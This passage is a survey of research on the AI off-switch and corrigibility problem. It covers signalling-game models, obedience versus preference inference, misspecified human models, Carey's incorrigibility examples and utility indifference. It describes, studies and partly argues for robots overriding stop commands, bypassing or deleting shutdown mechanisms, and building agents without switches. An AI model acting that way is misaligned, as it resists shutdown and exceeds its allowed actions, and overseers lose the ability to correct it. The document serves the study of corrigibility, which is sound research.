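So far the robot's belief about U has been taken as given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model how the robot forms it. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message, and the other player acts on it. Here the message is a list of the human's choices between pairs of options. In their example, she is trying to make a good risotto, and the robot learns that she prefers 6.5 units of butter to 3.5, 7 to 5, and so on. From these choices, the robot infers a range of utility functions she might have and assigns a probability to each region of that range. When it then considers a new recipe, it can cook that recipe, stay with the best one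 she already knows, or let her decide.

The human is boundedly rational, meaning that she reasons as well as her limited abilities allow. Random noise enters her judgement, both when she states her preferences and when she gives her verdict, so she can mix up two recipes that she likes about equally. The results match those of the off-switch paper:

- If she makes no errors and the robot is uncertain, deferring is always optimal.
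- If she makes no errors and the robot is certain, deferring ties with the better alternative.
- If she errs and the robot is certain, deferring is never optimal.
- If she errs and the robot is uncertain, it depends on the numbers, as it did in Theorem 2.

When the human is fallible, then, uncertainty is necessary for deference but does not guarantee it.

Benavoli and colleagues also model a human whose limitation is not random. She recognises the better option whenever the gap between the two exceeds a threshold, and otherwise cannot choose. A robot with no uncertainty is then worse off deferring only if the gap is below her threshold. Above it, the robot again does equally well by deferring or deciding for itself. This fits the earlier point about Corollary 1 that, for such a robot, the value of deferring depends only on whether she will get this particular case right.

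They argue that Wängberg and colleagues unrealistically assume a human who sometimes minimises her own utility, and that the robot in their model never learns her preferences. The second criticism is more serious, because a model that fixes the robot's belief in advance cannot show how the robot became confident. The first matters less, because the utility-minimiser is only a way to describe a human choosing the worse of two options, and it leaves the value of waiting unchanged.

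Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a random utility function, generated 30 noisy preferences from it and had the robot estimate the function in four ways. One method kept only the most probable function, and a robot using it never deferred, as the proof already implied. The other three methods kept a range of possible functions, with differing accuracy, and robots using them deferred in some runs. The more useful result is that the choice among these three made little difference, so a rough estimate of uncertainty was almost as good as a careful one.

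### The price of asking

So far, waiting has carried no penalty. If waiting reduces the robot's utility by c, the robot should wait only if Δ exceeds c. In the running example, this means ε + c/10 must be below both q and 1 − q. A penalty of 0.5 therefore narrows the range of q in which the robot waits exactly as much as a 5 per cent error rate does, even if the human is perfectly rational.

Any penalty for deferring is enough to stop a robot that is certain from doing so, because its Δ is at most zero even without the penalty. Benavoli and colleagues prove this in their signalling game by penalising each message, including the extra one that deferring requires. The robot then never defers, even to a human who makes no mistakes. They advise anyone who values the off switch not to penalise the robot for sending messages. Following this advice removes one thing that could tip an indifferent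 robot against deferring, but it gives a robot that is certain no positive reason to ask.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how the penalty for asking matters when the robot knows something the human does not. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but the operator on the floor cannot see this. The grab is worth −840 to her if the bracket fails and +430 if it holds. The robot can go ahead or ask her first, which carries a penalty of 100, but it cannot switch itself off. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to her having these preferences and 0.5 to her being content with the grab whether or not the bracket holds.

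If she understands that the robot asks only when it has detected a danger, she will stop it. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance that she minds, times 840, is more than 100, so the chance must be above about 0.12. In general, the threshold is the loss from asking divided by the harm averted, after subtracting any burden on her from stepping in. Below that threshold, the robot goes ahead without asking, although it has detected that the bracket will fail.

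The outcome is worse if the operator does not take the question as a warning. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard, so she values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would allow it. The robot can predict this, and asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so it does not ask, and the shelf comes down. Confidently predicting permission removes the robot's reason to ask, just as predicting a stop would. But she would give permission only because she does not know that the hazard is real. Tong therefore recommends making the question informative, for instance by having the robot ask so rarely that the operator takes notice when it does.

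### How much uncertainty to build in

If confidence removes a robot's reason to wait, designers might want to make the robot less confident than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine the drawbacks of doing so. In their model, a designer builds a robot for a customer he has not met. He knows how preferences vary across the customer base, and the robot will receive a noisy observation of what this customer wants. The designer can make the robot treat that observation as noisier than it is, which keeps the robot's belief wide and Δ high.

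They found that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty is exactly what the evidence supports. Making the robot more uncertain than that keeps raising Δ but lowers the value to the customer. The loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Suppose a robot can propose one of two actions, one worth +10 and the other −10, and has a hint that correctly identifies the good one nine times in ten. The customer is rational and vetoes the bad action. If the robot follows the hint, it delivers 9 on average, and Δ is 1. If it ignores the hint, it delivers only 5 on average, and Δ rises to 5. The robot then has much more reason to wait for her decision, but she can only reject a bad proposal, not supply the good one. With ten actions, only one of them good, a robot that follows the hint still delivers 9 on average, while one that ignores it delivers 1.

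An overconfident robot may fail to wait when it should. With the noisily rational human from before (β = 3.4, |μ| = 10), if the evidence supports a σ of 10, waiting is worth 0.40 more than the best alternative. A robot that believes σ is 5 calculates a Δ of −0.45 and does not wait, so it loses the 0.40 and the human loses the chance to correct it. In the opposite case, a robot that should have a σ of 5 but has been given one of 10 waits when it should not and loses 0.45.

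## Obeying orders or inferring preferences

The off-switch game covers a single decision. A robot that works for the same person for months hears many orders from her and learns something about what she wants from each one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) asks whether such a robot should keep obeying or act on what it has learned. They think a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

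### Orders as evidence

In each round of the model, the human orders one of the available actions, and the robot either obeys or takes a different action. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as its speed or how much noise it makes. The weights, θ, are the human's preferences, which never change and which the robot does not know but the human does. Each round's situation is independent of the last, so the robot cannot gain by experimenting now to do better later.

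The human is noisily rational, ordering each action with probability proportional to e^(value/β). For two options, this reduces to the formula in the previous section.

Unlike a robot that waits in the off-switch game, this one is free to ignore the order once it has heard it.

A blindly obedient robot always carries out the latest order. A preference-inferring robot estimates θ from all the orders so far, including the latest, and takes whichever action is best according to that estimate. Milli and colleagues compare robots on two measures:

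- Obedience is the probability that the robot does what the latest order says.
- The autonomy advantage is the extra reward the robot earns, on average, by following its estimate and not the order.

The autonomy advantage of a blindly obedient robot is always zero, so a robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

### What a correct model guarantees

The optimal robot has a nonnegative autonomy advantage in every round (Theorem 1). This robot starts with a correct probability distribution over θ, updates it after each order, and takes the action that is best for the average of the θ values that remain plausible. Because rewards are weighted sums, that action also has the highest expected reward. The ordered action is one of the robot's options, so its choice is at least as good in expectation, though any single refusal may still turn out badly.

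Theorem 2 shows that if the robot's estimate converges to the true θ, the robot eventually follows an order only when the order is optimal. Its autonomy advantage then reaches its maximum, the difference between the reward from the best orders and the reward from the orders the human actually gives. The robot therefore eventually gains more by not following every order when the human's orders are worse.

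According to Theorem 3, the optimal robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is rational. An order from a rational human rules out every θ for which another action would have been better. The ordered action is therefore best for every remaining θ, and so also for their average, however much the robot has learned. Conversely, a robot that eventually learns θ will recognise and refuse a bad order, so if it never refuses, the human must never give one. This half of the proof requires the human's orders to carry information about θ, so it does not cover a human who gives orders at random.

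### The benefit of the doubt

Averaging over every plausible θ can take too much computation in a complex environment. Maximum likelihood takes less, because it picks the single θ that would have made the human's orders most probable and ignores any prior belief about θ. Under Theorem 4, a maximum-likelihood robot follows a noisily rational human's first order as long as some θ makes that order the best choice. (The proof needs a cap on the size of θ, since otherwise a larger θ would always make a single order more probable.) If no θ did, no preference-inferring robot would follow the order, so the maximum-likelihood robot is at least as obedient to the first order as any other preference-inferring robot. Milli and colleagues describe this as giving the human the benefit of the doubt.

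The optimal robot may disobey its first order, because it also takes its prior belief into account. The robot in an earlier example overrode a stop because it was already 99 per cent sure that its action was good. A maximum-likelihood robot would obey the same stop if that were its first order, since a stop is more likely when the action is bad.

A stop order can fail the condition that some θ must make the order best. Milli and colleagues give an example of three actions with feature vectors (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action better than both of the others, and at best all three tie. If the middle action is to switch off, no preference the robot can represent would give it a positive reason to obey a stop order, even on the first day. The designer could fix this by adding a feature that is 1 when the robot is running and 0 when it is off. A human who wants the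 robot off then has a negative weight on that feature, so stopping can be the best action.

### Obedience in the simulations

Milli and colleagues simulated a maximum-likelihood robot with 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2. They drew θ from a standard normal distribution at the start of each run and drew new features for every action in each round. A rough calculation from these settings suggests that the human orders the best action a little less than half the time.

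When there are as many features as actions and all the features are random, every action is the best choice for some θ, so Theorem 4 implies that the robot always obeys the first order. Over the next 100 rounds, which Milli and colleagues plot, the robot's obedience fell towards the probability that the human's order was optimal, and its autonomy advantage rose towards the maximum as it learned. By the end, the robot had learned this human's preferences well and was refusing about half of her orders.

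They also varied β from 1 to 10. The robot eventually gained more when the human was more error-prone, but it took longer to do so because her orders were noisier evidence of her preferences.

None of the ten actions in these simulations was to stop. The features of all ten were drawn the same way, so the falling curve describes obedience to orders in general.

### Inferring a house in Minecraft

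Laidlaw and colleagues tried preference inference on a much larger problem. In their assistance game, a human and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, a block-building video game. Only the human can see the plan of the house. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types (counting air), and there are more than 10^400 possible plans. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal and lose a point for each incorrect one. The human gives no orders, so the assistant has to infer the plan from what she builds and breaks.

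PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, barely helped. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding it only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from acting.

Laidlaw and colleagues' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the plan and the human's next action, and a search through possible continuations uses these predictions to choose the assistant's move. They tested it with a simulated human on houses it had not seen in training. The assistant built 27 per cent of the house, compared with 7 per cent for the best PPO assistant, and reduced the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 200 to 158.

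Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans for training assistants. Two of them simply pursued reward, and one of those two was approximately noisily rational. These two predicted real players' actions poorly, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. The best assistants were trained with simulated humans that combined planning with imitation of recorded players. These results are a reason for caution about Theorem 4, which assumes a noisily rational human.

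Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with an expert human player. Participants rated the helpfulness of the three helpers on a five-point scale:

| Helper | Average rating |
|---|---|
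| Imitation-trained assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

Participants needed significantly fewer actions when building with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had placed several wrong blocks and a participant broke one or two, it would break the others. A robot that did no more than carry out each correction would have left those in place.

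No condition included a stop order. The assistant could move, place a block, break one or do nothing, and players could object to its work only by undoing it. If the human's actions had included a stop, the network that predicts her next action would have had to predict stops too.

### The same stop on day 1 and day 101

Neither set of experiments included an order to stop, but we can use Milli and colleagues' model to work out how a preference-inferring robot would respond to one. Suppose a robot vacuums its owner's study every afternoon. This is worth +10 to her if she likes having it done then and −10 if she does not, and stopping is worth 0. Each day, as the robot starts, she says either "carry on" or "stop", and 5 per cent of the time she says the wrong one. At first, the robot considers both preferences equally likely.

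On day 1 she says "stop", which raises the probability that vacuuming is bad from 50% to 95%. Continuing would now be worth −9 on average, so the robot stops.

Over the first 100 days, she says "carry on" 95 times and "stop" five times, counting day 1. Each "carry on" multiplies the odds that vacuuming is good by 19, and each "stop" divides them by 19, so after 100 days they are 19^90 to 1. When she says "stop" again on day 101, the odds fall only to 19^89 to 1, so the robot overrides her.

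The robot could refuse in fewer than 100 days. If she had said "carry on" on each of the first two days, it would have refused a "stop" on the third.

If the model is correct, the robot is right to refuse on day 101, because she almost certainly likes the vacuuming and ordered the stop by mistake. From then on the robot follows the 95 per cent of her orders that are optimal and ignores the rest, as Theorem 2 predicts. Refusing a mistaken stop gains 10, so the robot's autonomy advantage is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 a day.

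But suppose a baby now sleeps in the study in the afternoons, and the owner no longer wants it vacuumed. The robot's model treats her tastes as fixed, so the robot interprets her new order to stop as another slip. She would have to say "stop" 91 days in a row before the robot concluded that it should probably stop.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) allow the human's preferences to change from round to round. Their assistant also sees the reward after each round, which Milli and colleagues' robot does not. They give learning rules for both players and prove that, over a long enough series of rounds, the average reward is at least about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture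 about computation is false. The guarantee assumes that the sequence of preferences is settled before play begins, so it does not cover a human whose preferences change in response to what the assistant does.

### Refusing an order and refusing a stop

Refusing an order can serve the person who gave it. Scientific American's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"* describes a car told to reverse while a dog is asleep behind it, and a kitchen robot told to lift a knife and walk forward while it is standing behind the chef. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), which models a human leader and an agent that may disobey, cites a body of work that treats such refusals as necessary for safe autonomous systems.

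In both of these examples, however, the robot refuses by staying still, whereas a robot that refuses a stop command keeps going. If the car is wrong about the dog, its owner loses a little time and can look behind the car herself, but if a robot wrongly refuses to stop, its owner may have no other way to intervene.

Refusing an order to stop can still be right, as it was for the car with the toddler on board. Theorem 1 also applies to such cases, provided the robot's model is correct.

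Opponents of refusal object to that condition because people want an off switch partly in case the robot's model is wrong, and a guarantee that assumes a correct model does not cover that case. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that a robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command depends on the command being informative about what is valuable, and that a programmer's error can remove this incentive. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares the off switch to an employer's power to end an employee's contract, which protects the company if the employee will not accept correction. It warns that a system is dangerous if it can prevent people from switching it off and its goals, or its method of inferring them, were wrong from the start. Milli and colleagues found in their own simulations that a robot whose model omits something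 the human cares about can do worse than a blindly obedient one.

A defender of inference can reply that the robot should include its own faults in the model. Return to the vacuuming robot on day 101, certain by now of its owner's taste. Suppose that each day there is a probability f that it has developed a fault it cannot detect, such as a damaged battery that could start a fire, and that carrying on with the fault is worth −1,000. The owner can see the fault and says "stop" 95 per cent of the time when it is present. Overriding every stop then gains 0.05 × 10 on days without a fault and loses 0.95 × 1,000 on days with one, so it is worth

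0.5(1 − f) − 950f

a day, compared with obeying every stop. This is negative if f is above about 1 in 1,900. At f = 1 in 1,000, a robot with the right figure carries on as long as it hears nothing but halts when it receives a stop, even after 95 days of "carry on". The stop has become informative again, because the robot can now explain it by something other than her taste or a slip.

The reply works only if the robot's estimate of f is about right. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000 but the robot puts it at 1 in 10,000, it overrides the stop. The owner's protection against faults then depends on the robot's estimate of how likely they are, which may itself be faulty. The objection seems right on this point, and it is stronger for a stop than for most other orders. In the example, obeying every stop loses only half a point a day when no fault is present, and it protects the owner even if the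 robot has misjudged f.

Milli and colleagues reach a similar compromise for orders in general. They want robots to eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but to err on the side of obedience until the models are better. Carey suggests that following a shutdown command should depend on less than the robot's whole model of human preferences, for example on one small, verified module working correctly.

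A module that obeyed every stop command would also stop the car when the toddler pressed the switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable shutdown behaviour may vary between them. A designer could then require the car to obey whenever an adult is in it and make an exception for a small child travelling alone. But if the car had to infer from its model of human preferences whether the exception applied, a fault in that model could again lead it to ignore a warranted stop. A child lock on the switch would keep the toddler from pressing it without requiring the car to infer anyone's preferences.

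## When the robot's model of the human is wrong

The guarantees for a preference-inferring robot assume that its model of the human is correct. Milli and colleagues argue that human preferences are so complex that the model will almost certainly be wrong in places, and that the autonomy advantage can then become "rebellion regret". Some errors are harmless, but a single wrong sign can make the robot ignore every stop command.

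### How error-prone she is

A noisily rational human's orders depend on her preferences, θ, and her tendency to err, β, only through the ratio θ/β. If a maximum-likelihood robot believes that β is twice its true size, it will estimate a θ that is also twice too large. Doubling every weight does not change which action comes out best, so the robot does exactly what it would have done with the right β. This is half of Theorem 5 of Milli and colleagues. (The proof lets θ take any size, so it does not strictly cover a robot with the cap that Theorem 4 needs.)

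The optimal robot lacks this protection because it weighs her orders against its prior belief, and β determines how much they count. Suppose it gives an action a 10 per cent chance of being worth −10 and otherwise expects +10, and she errs 5 per cent of the time. If she says "stop", the chance that the action is bad rises to 68 per cent, and the robot should halt. If the robot instead thinks she errs 20 per cent of the time, the chance rises only to 31 per cent, and the robot overrides her. A maximum-likelihood robot would halt in both cases if this were her first order.

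Milli and colleagues suggest that designers may therefore prefer the approximation to the "optimal" robot. But the approximation protects only against the robot misjudging how noisy a noisily rational human is, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people are not noisily rational.

### Missing and surplus features

Milli and colleagues also simulated maximum-likelihood robots that were wrong about which features of an action the human cares about. Robots whose models included extra features were more obedient than a robot with the correct model, and their autonomy advantage still rose to the maximum. Robots whose models lacked features were less obedient than they should have been, and their autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a blindly obedient robot.

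The vacuuming robot, for example, refused to stop on day 101 because its model had no feature for whether somebody was asleep in the study, where the baby was. Suppose the model had included that feature. Nobody slept there during the first 100 days, so the robot would have learned nothing about it from the owner's orders. On day 101, it would still assign equal probability to vacuuming around a sleeping baby being worth +10 or −10 to her. Her "stop" would raise the probability of −10 to 95 per cent, and the robot would halt immediately instead of after 91 orders to stop.

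Adding a feature that she does not care about also makes the robot more obedient, but does little harm. If the model includes whether the cat is in the room, the robot is similarly uncertain the first time the cat wanders in. If she then says "stop" by mistake, the robot halts and she loses 10. After a few more visits, the robot has learned that the cat makes no difference. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of a more complex model.

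### A trial period

A robot with missing features should obey, but it does not know they are missing. Milli and colleagues propose a trial period to find out. For a fixed number of rounds, the robot obeys every order. After each one, it estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether the ordered action is best under that estimate. By Theorem 4, an order passes this check whenever some θ makes the ordered action best. If the share of orders that pass is not close to one, the robot probably has the wrong features, and it obeys every order from then on. Otherwise, it begins to act on the preferences it has inferred from all the human's orders together.

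In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the trial lasted ten orders. The check improved the performance of robots with missing features and made no difference to robots with none missing. It relies on a property of maximum likelihood, and they know of no equally simple test for the optimal robot.

The check works best when the robot has many actions and few features, because many orders then cannot be best under any θ. It is useless when the only orders are "carry on" and "stop". If the robot's features differ at all between the two, some weights make carrying on better and others make stopping better, so every order passes. The vacuuming robot would therefore have passed its trial whether or not a baby was present.

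### A wrong sign

Carey examines a more basic error, in the formula that turns θ into rewards. He extends the model of Milli and colleagues by letting the robot's reward formula differ from the human's and by adding what he calls button states, where the robot can shut down.

In the simplest game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. With probability 0.1, a programmer has mistakenly given the robot the formula 2 + 52θ for the risky action.

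| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, according to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |

The robot has the right prior over θ but does not allow for the possibility that its formula is wrong. It assumes that the human has a less than 1 per cent chance of picking an order at random and otherwise gives the best one.

Carey asks whether the human can give orders in a way that earns a positive reward on average, and in this game she cannot. The faulty robot believes the risky action is better whatever θ is, so it takes that action whatever she orders. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and θ = 1, which contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the average. No outcome in the other 95 per cent is worth more than 2, so the average is at most 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6. The best she can achieve is −1.05, which is below this bound because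 even a sound robot earns only 1 when θ = 1.

Carey then adds an off switch. After the robot has chosen the risky action but before it does any damage, the human can order it to shut down, which is worth 0. A sound robot would understand this order. The faulty robot expects carrying on to be worth 2 or 54, depending on θ, so it considers the order a mistake under either value and attributes it to a random slip. Slips are equally likely under both values, so the robot learns nothing about θ from the order, just as it learns nothing from the lightning in the off-switch game, and repeating the order would not help.

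The negative total depends on the numbers Carey chose. If the probability of the sign error were below about 6 per cent, the total would be positive even without a working switch. But a robot with the error ignores the shutdown command, however rare the error is.

Suppose the designers hard-code the stop, so that the robot always shuts down when told to and otherwise acts as before. The human can now order the safe action, then order a stop if the robot takes the risky one anyway. A sound robot obeys the first order and earns 1, and a faulty one obeys the second and earns 0, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Carey offers this as one example of a winning strategy. If the human uses it only when θ = 1, and orders the risky action when θ = 0, she averages 1.45. That is 2.5 more than her best result without the hard-coded stop, which equals the loss the faulty robot caused before.

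### Attempts to protect the stop

A hard-coded stop works only if the robot reaches a point where the human can use it. Carey gives the robot a way to avoid that point, then tries to remove its incentive to do so by changing the reward for shutdown.

| Version of the game (stop hard-coded in each) | What the faulty robot does when θ = 1 | Can the human gain on average? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot can bypass the switch | Bypasses it | No |
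| Large reward for shutdown | Shuts down, as a sound robot also does | No, she gets 0 |
| Indifference, and a bypass costs a little | Shuts down when told | Yes |
| Indifference, and a bypass earns a little | Bypasses the switch | No |

In the first version, the faulty robot expects the human to stop it only by mistake, with a probability below 1 per cent. It calculates that even this small chance puts a reward of 2 or 54 at risk, so it takes the detour. The detour is an override, made before she has given any stop command. Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Utility indifference* describes a similar problem in software, where an agent that can rewrite its own code will remove its shutdown function if it foresees that the function will interfere with its goal.

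A large reward for shutdown gets the faulty robot to halt, but the sound robot receives the same reward. It gets more reward from shutting itself down than from any useful work, so it halts too. In slides on this trade-off, Hadfield-Menell identifies the key issue as getting the robot to value being shut down by the human differently from shutting itself down. One option is to penalise the robot for shutting itself down, but then the designer has to list every action that counts as doing so. For example, a robot forbidden to press its own off switch could still let its battery run flat.

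#### Making the robot indifferent

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, sets the reward for shutting down equal to the reward the robot would have expected from carrying on, so the robot neither gains nor loses by shutting down. In a simple version that Carey tests, the robot calculates this compensation when it reaches the button state. The faulty robot considers both values of θ equally likely, so it expects 28 from carrying on and receives 28 for shutting down.

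Whether this works depends on whether a detour around the switch slightly lowers or raises the robot's reward. If it lowers the reward, the robot stays on the path and shuts down when told, and the human can win with the same orders as before. If it raises the reward, the robot takes the detour, and the human may lose 50. Carey thinks a small gain is as realistic as a small loss, since the robot might find another use for the switch's hardware. He adds that the detour could equally represent building a new agent without a switch or removing the parts that carry out a shutdown.

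Including the detour in the compensation would make the robot indifferent between its options, so its choice would often be undefined. If it broke ties by deferring to the human, it would defer whenever it could affect its chance of shutdown, and there would be little point in letting it decide anything.

Arbital describes a further flaw in Armstrong's original formula, which compensates the robot for a press with the best value it could get from its normal goal minus the best it could get from its shutdown goal. Suppose the normal goal is worth 10 and an orderly shutdown 4. The compensation is 6, so a press leaves the robot with 10. Now suppose the robot considers deleting its shutdown function, so that it could get only −100 after a press. The compensation would rise to 110 and the total would still be 10, so the robot sees no loss from deleting the function and has no reason to keep it.

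A related method fixes the robot's estimate of the chance of a press at, say, 25 per cent, whatever the robot does. The robot then has no reason to try to change that chance, but it can still change which events coincide with a press. In Arbital's example, the robot would act as if it could give a lottery ticket a 75 per cent chance of winning by buying the ticket and committing itself to press the button if the ticket loses.

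#### Not expecting the stop

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists "effective disbelief" among the aims of such methods, where the agent behaves as if a particular event could never happen. A robot that behaved as if it could never be shut down would have no predicted shutdown to act on, so it would neither avoid the switch nor halt in advance.

An agent's learning method can affect whether it learns to avoid interruptions. According to Arbital's account of work by Orseau and Armstrong, a standard Q-learning agent values each situation by the best thing it could do next, so interruptions do not teach it to avoid the situations where they happen. A SARSA agent learns from what actually happened next, so it may come to avoid those situations.

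The drawback of making a robot indifferent to being stopped is that it also makes no preparations for a stop. *Human Control* (2023) points out that an indifferent agent may build other agents that will not shut down. It proves that utility indifference works under four conditions: the agent's indifference doesn't make the human less vigilant, she can still shut everything down (including any agents it has built), its prior allows for every instruction she might give, and caution has no downside. An indifferent robot has no reason of its own to make sure the first two hold.

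### A robot that cannot tell two actions apart

The trial period could catch the sign error. When θ = 1, the human orders the safe action, which is never the best choice under the faulty formula. Her orders would fail the check, and the robot would go back to obeying. This assumes that the trial does no harm and that the robot can carry out orders it disagrees with. Carey accepts that a trial would prevent a bad plan if the robot's picture of the world were otherwise intact.

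He then describes a robot for which that is not true. The human repeatedly chooses between a better action and a worse one. The robot's programming treats the two as a single action, and whenever the robot decides to take that action, it performs the worse one. During the trial, she keeps choosing the better action. The robot records only the single action, predicts that she will choose it again, and is right every time. After the trial, it always performs the worse action.

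If shutting down is the better action, the robot ignores every stop command from then on, believing that it is doing exactly what the human wants. For example, a robot that treats "shut down" and "pause for a second" as the same command could predict every shutdown command its owner will ever give, but it would pause and then resume work after each one.

Milli and colleagues propose checking whether the robot would obey each order if it considered that order alone. Carey instead describes the trial as checking how accurately the robot predicts the human's orders. The conflating robot also passes the check that Milli and colleagues propose, since it has only one action to choose and every order it records is therefore the best available.

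More data or a longer trial would not expose the fault, because the robot records her orders in the same faulty terms it uses to predict them. A person who watched what the robot did after each order would notice the fault almost immediately. Someone other than the robot therefore has to test its model, by comparing its behaviour with the commands she actually gave.

### Errors in reading her behaviour

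Carey's examples involve programming mistakes, but a robot with no bugs can also misread the human. *The Veto Variable* notes that nobody can infer both a person's reward and her rationality from behaviour without normative assumptions. If an owner stops her robot every day, she may dislike what it does, or she may like it and reliably press the wrong button. Both explanations fit the record, and only an assumption about how people choose rules out the second.

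The robot usually assumes that the human is noisily rational. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that know which kind of irrationality a simulated human has with robots that always assume noisy rationality. The wrong assumption impaired inference far more than the irrationality itself. In one example, the human looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a better one further away. A robot that assumes she has considered both concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

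A robot can also be wrong about what the human could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she does not notice the cheaper, larger one beside it. If the robot thinks she saw both packets, it infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

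One experiment tested several ways a robot can be wrong about which options a human has, using a simulated human who demonstrates a route across a grid containing lava. In the worst version, she can choose only among poor routes, while the robot's list of her options leaves out some of those and includes better ones she does not have. Her choice could then be the worst on the robot's list, leading the robot to conclude that she wants a long walk through lava, the opposite of the truth. This version reduced the reward by 2.06 on average and by 24.7 in the worst case. When the robot's list included all her real options as well as the better ones, the average loss was only 0.23.

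The same mistake can make a robot misread silence. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that its action is bad and believes that its owner, who errs 5 per cent of the time, is standing by the off switch. She does not press it, so the robot lowers the probability to 32 per cent and carries on. If the switch was out of her reach, her silence was no evidence about the action, and the robot should have stayed at 90 per cent and halted.

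Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume the human has too many options rather than too few, much as Milli and colleagues recommend including extra features. The case of the silent owner shows a limit to this advice, because the extra option there was the press. Freedman and colleagues also say that a robot should fall back on a safe behaviour when it sees the human make a choice it had thought impossible.

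*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) addresses human input that is possible but hard to explain. It proposes that a robot should learn from a correction only to the extent that one of its hypotheses explains it. A follow-up study, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), tests this approach with a robot arm and finds that it helps the robot recognise input it cannot explain. The study also notes that a robot with the wrong hypotheses may still explain the input fairly well and mistake its own error for slight noise.

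A robot that cannot explain a stop command should still obey it. The robot is right not to draw conclusions about the human's preferences from the command, but if it also gives the command less weight in deciding whether to halt, it behaves like Carey's faulty robot.

#### Whether small errors stay small

No model of a human will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove results in both directions. The negative result is that, for any set of observed behaviour with continuous actions, there is a human who differs only slightly from the robot's model but whose true reward is very far from the one the robot infers. The proof constructs this human by changing her behaviour at exactly the points the robot observed, and Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely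 to occur in practice.

Hong and colleagues' positive result assumes that the human's behaviour responds to her preferences in a regular way. For instance, if she already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make her switch to vanilla. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred θ is at most 2/c times the average error in the model of her behaviour. The constant c reflects how sharply her behaviour distinguishes one θ from another, and the model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Improving the model therefore lowers the upper bound on the error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption, but in their experiments with simulated biases and human data, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors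 in the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are less hopeful in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They characterise exactly how far behaviour may depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given limit, and their analysis suggests that very mild departures can push the error past that limit.

Even the favourable bound does not protect against a sign error. A faulty robot in Carey's game puts the probability of a stop at less than 1 per cent when θ = 1, although the human would almost always give one. This is a large model error by Hong and colleagues' measure, even though the programmer got only one character wrong.

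### A small module or a richer model

Carey argues that the off-switch theorems could take the place of a working switch only if the robot were uncertain about everything that could matter. Reasoning about every possible world and every possible set of values is intractable, so designers will have to use approximations. These approximations would need to be free of bugs and let the robot keep learning what matters in all future circumstances.

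Carey's alternative, the small verified module, would watch for shutdown commands and override the robot's own choice of action. The robot should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. All this should hold even if the robot's reward function, prior or list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a system could quite feasibly be described within the CIRL framework, but his paper does not provide one.

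Later proposals partly address this. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of separate utilities is enough for corrigibility in a one-step version of the partially observable off-switch game. It defines the switch as working in a given state if waiting and then receiving a stop command would turn the robot off. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to change a goal so that the agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise pursues its goal. An extension covers any new agents the agent creates.

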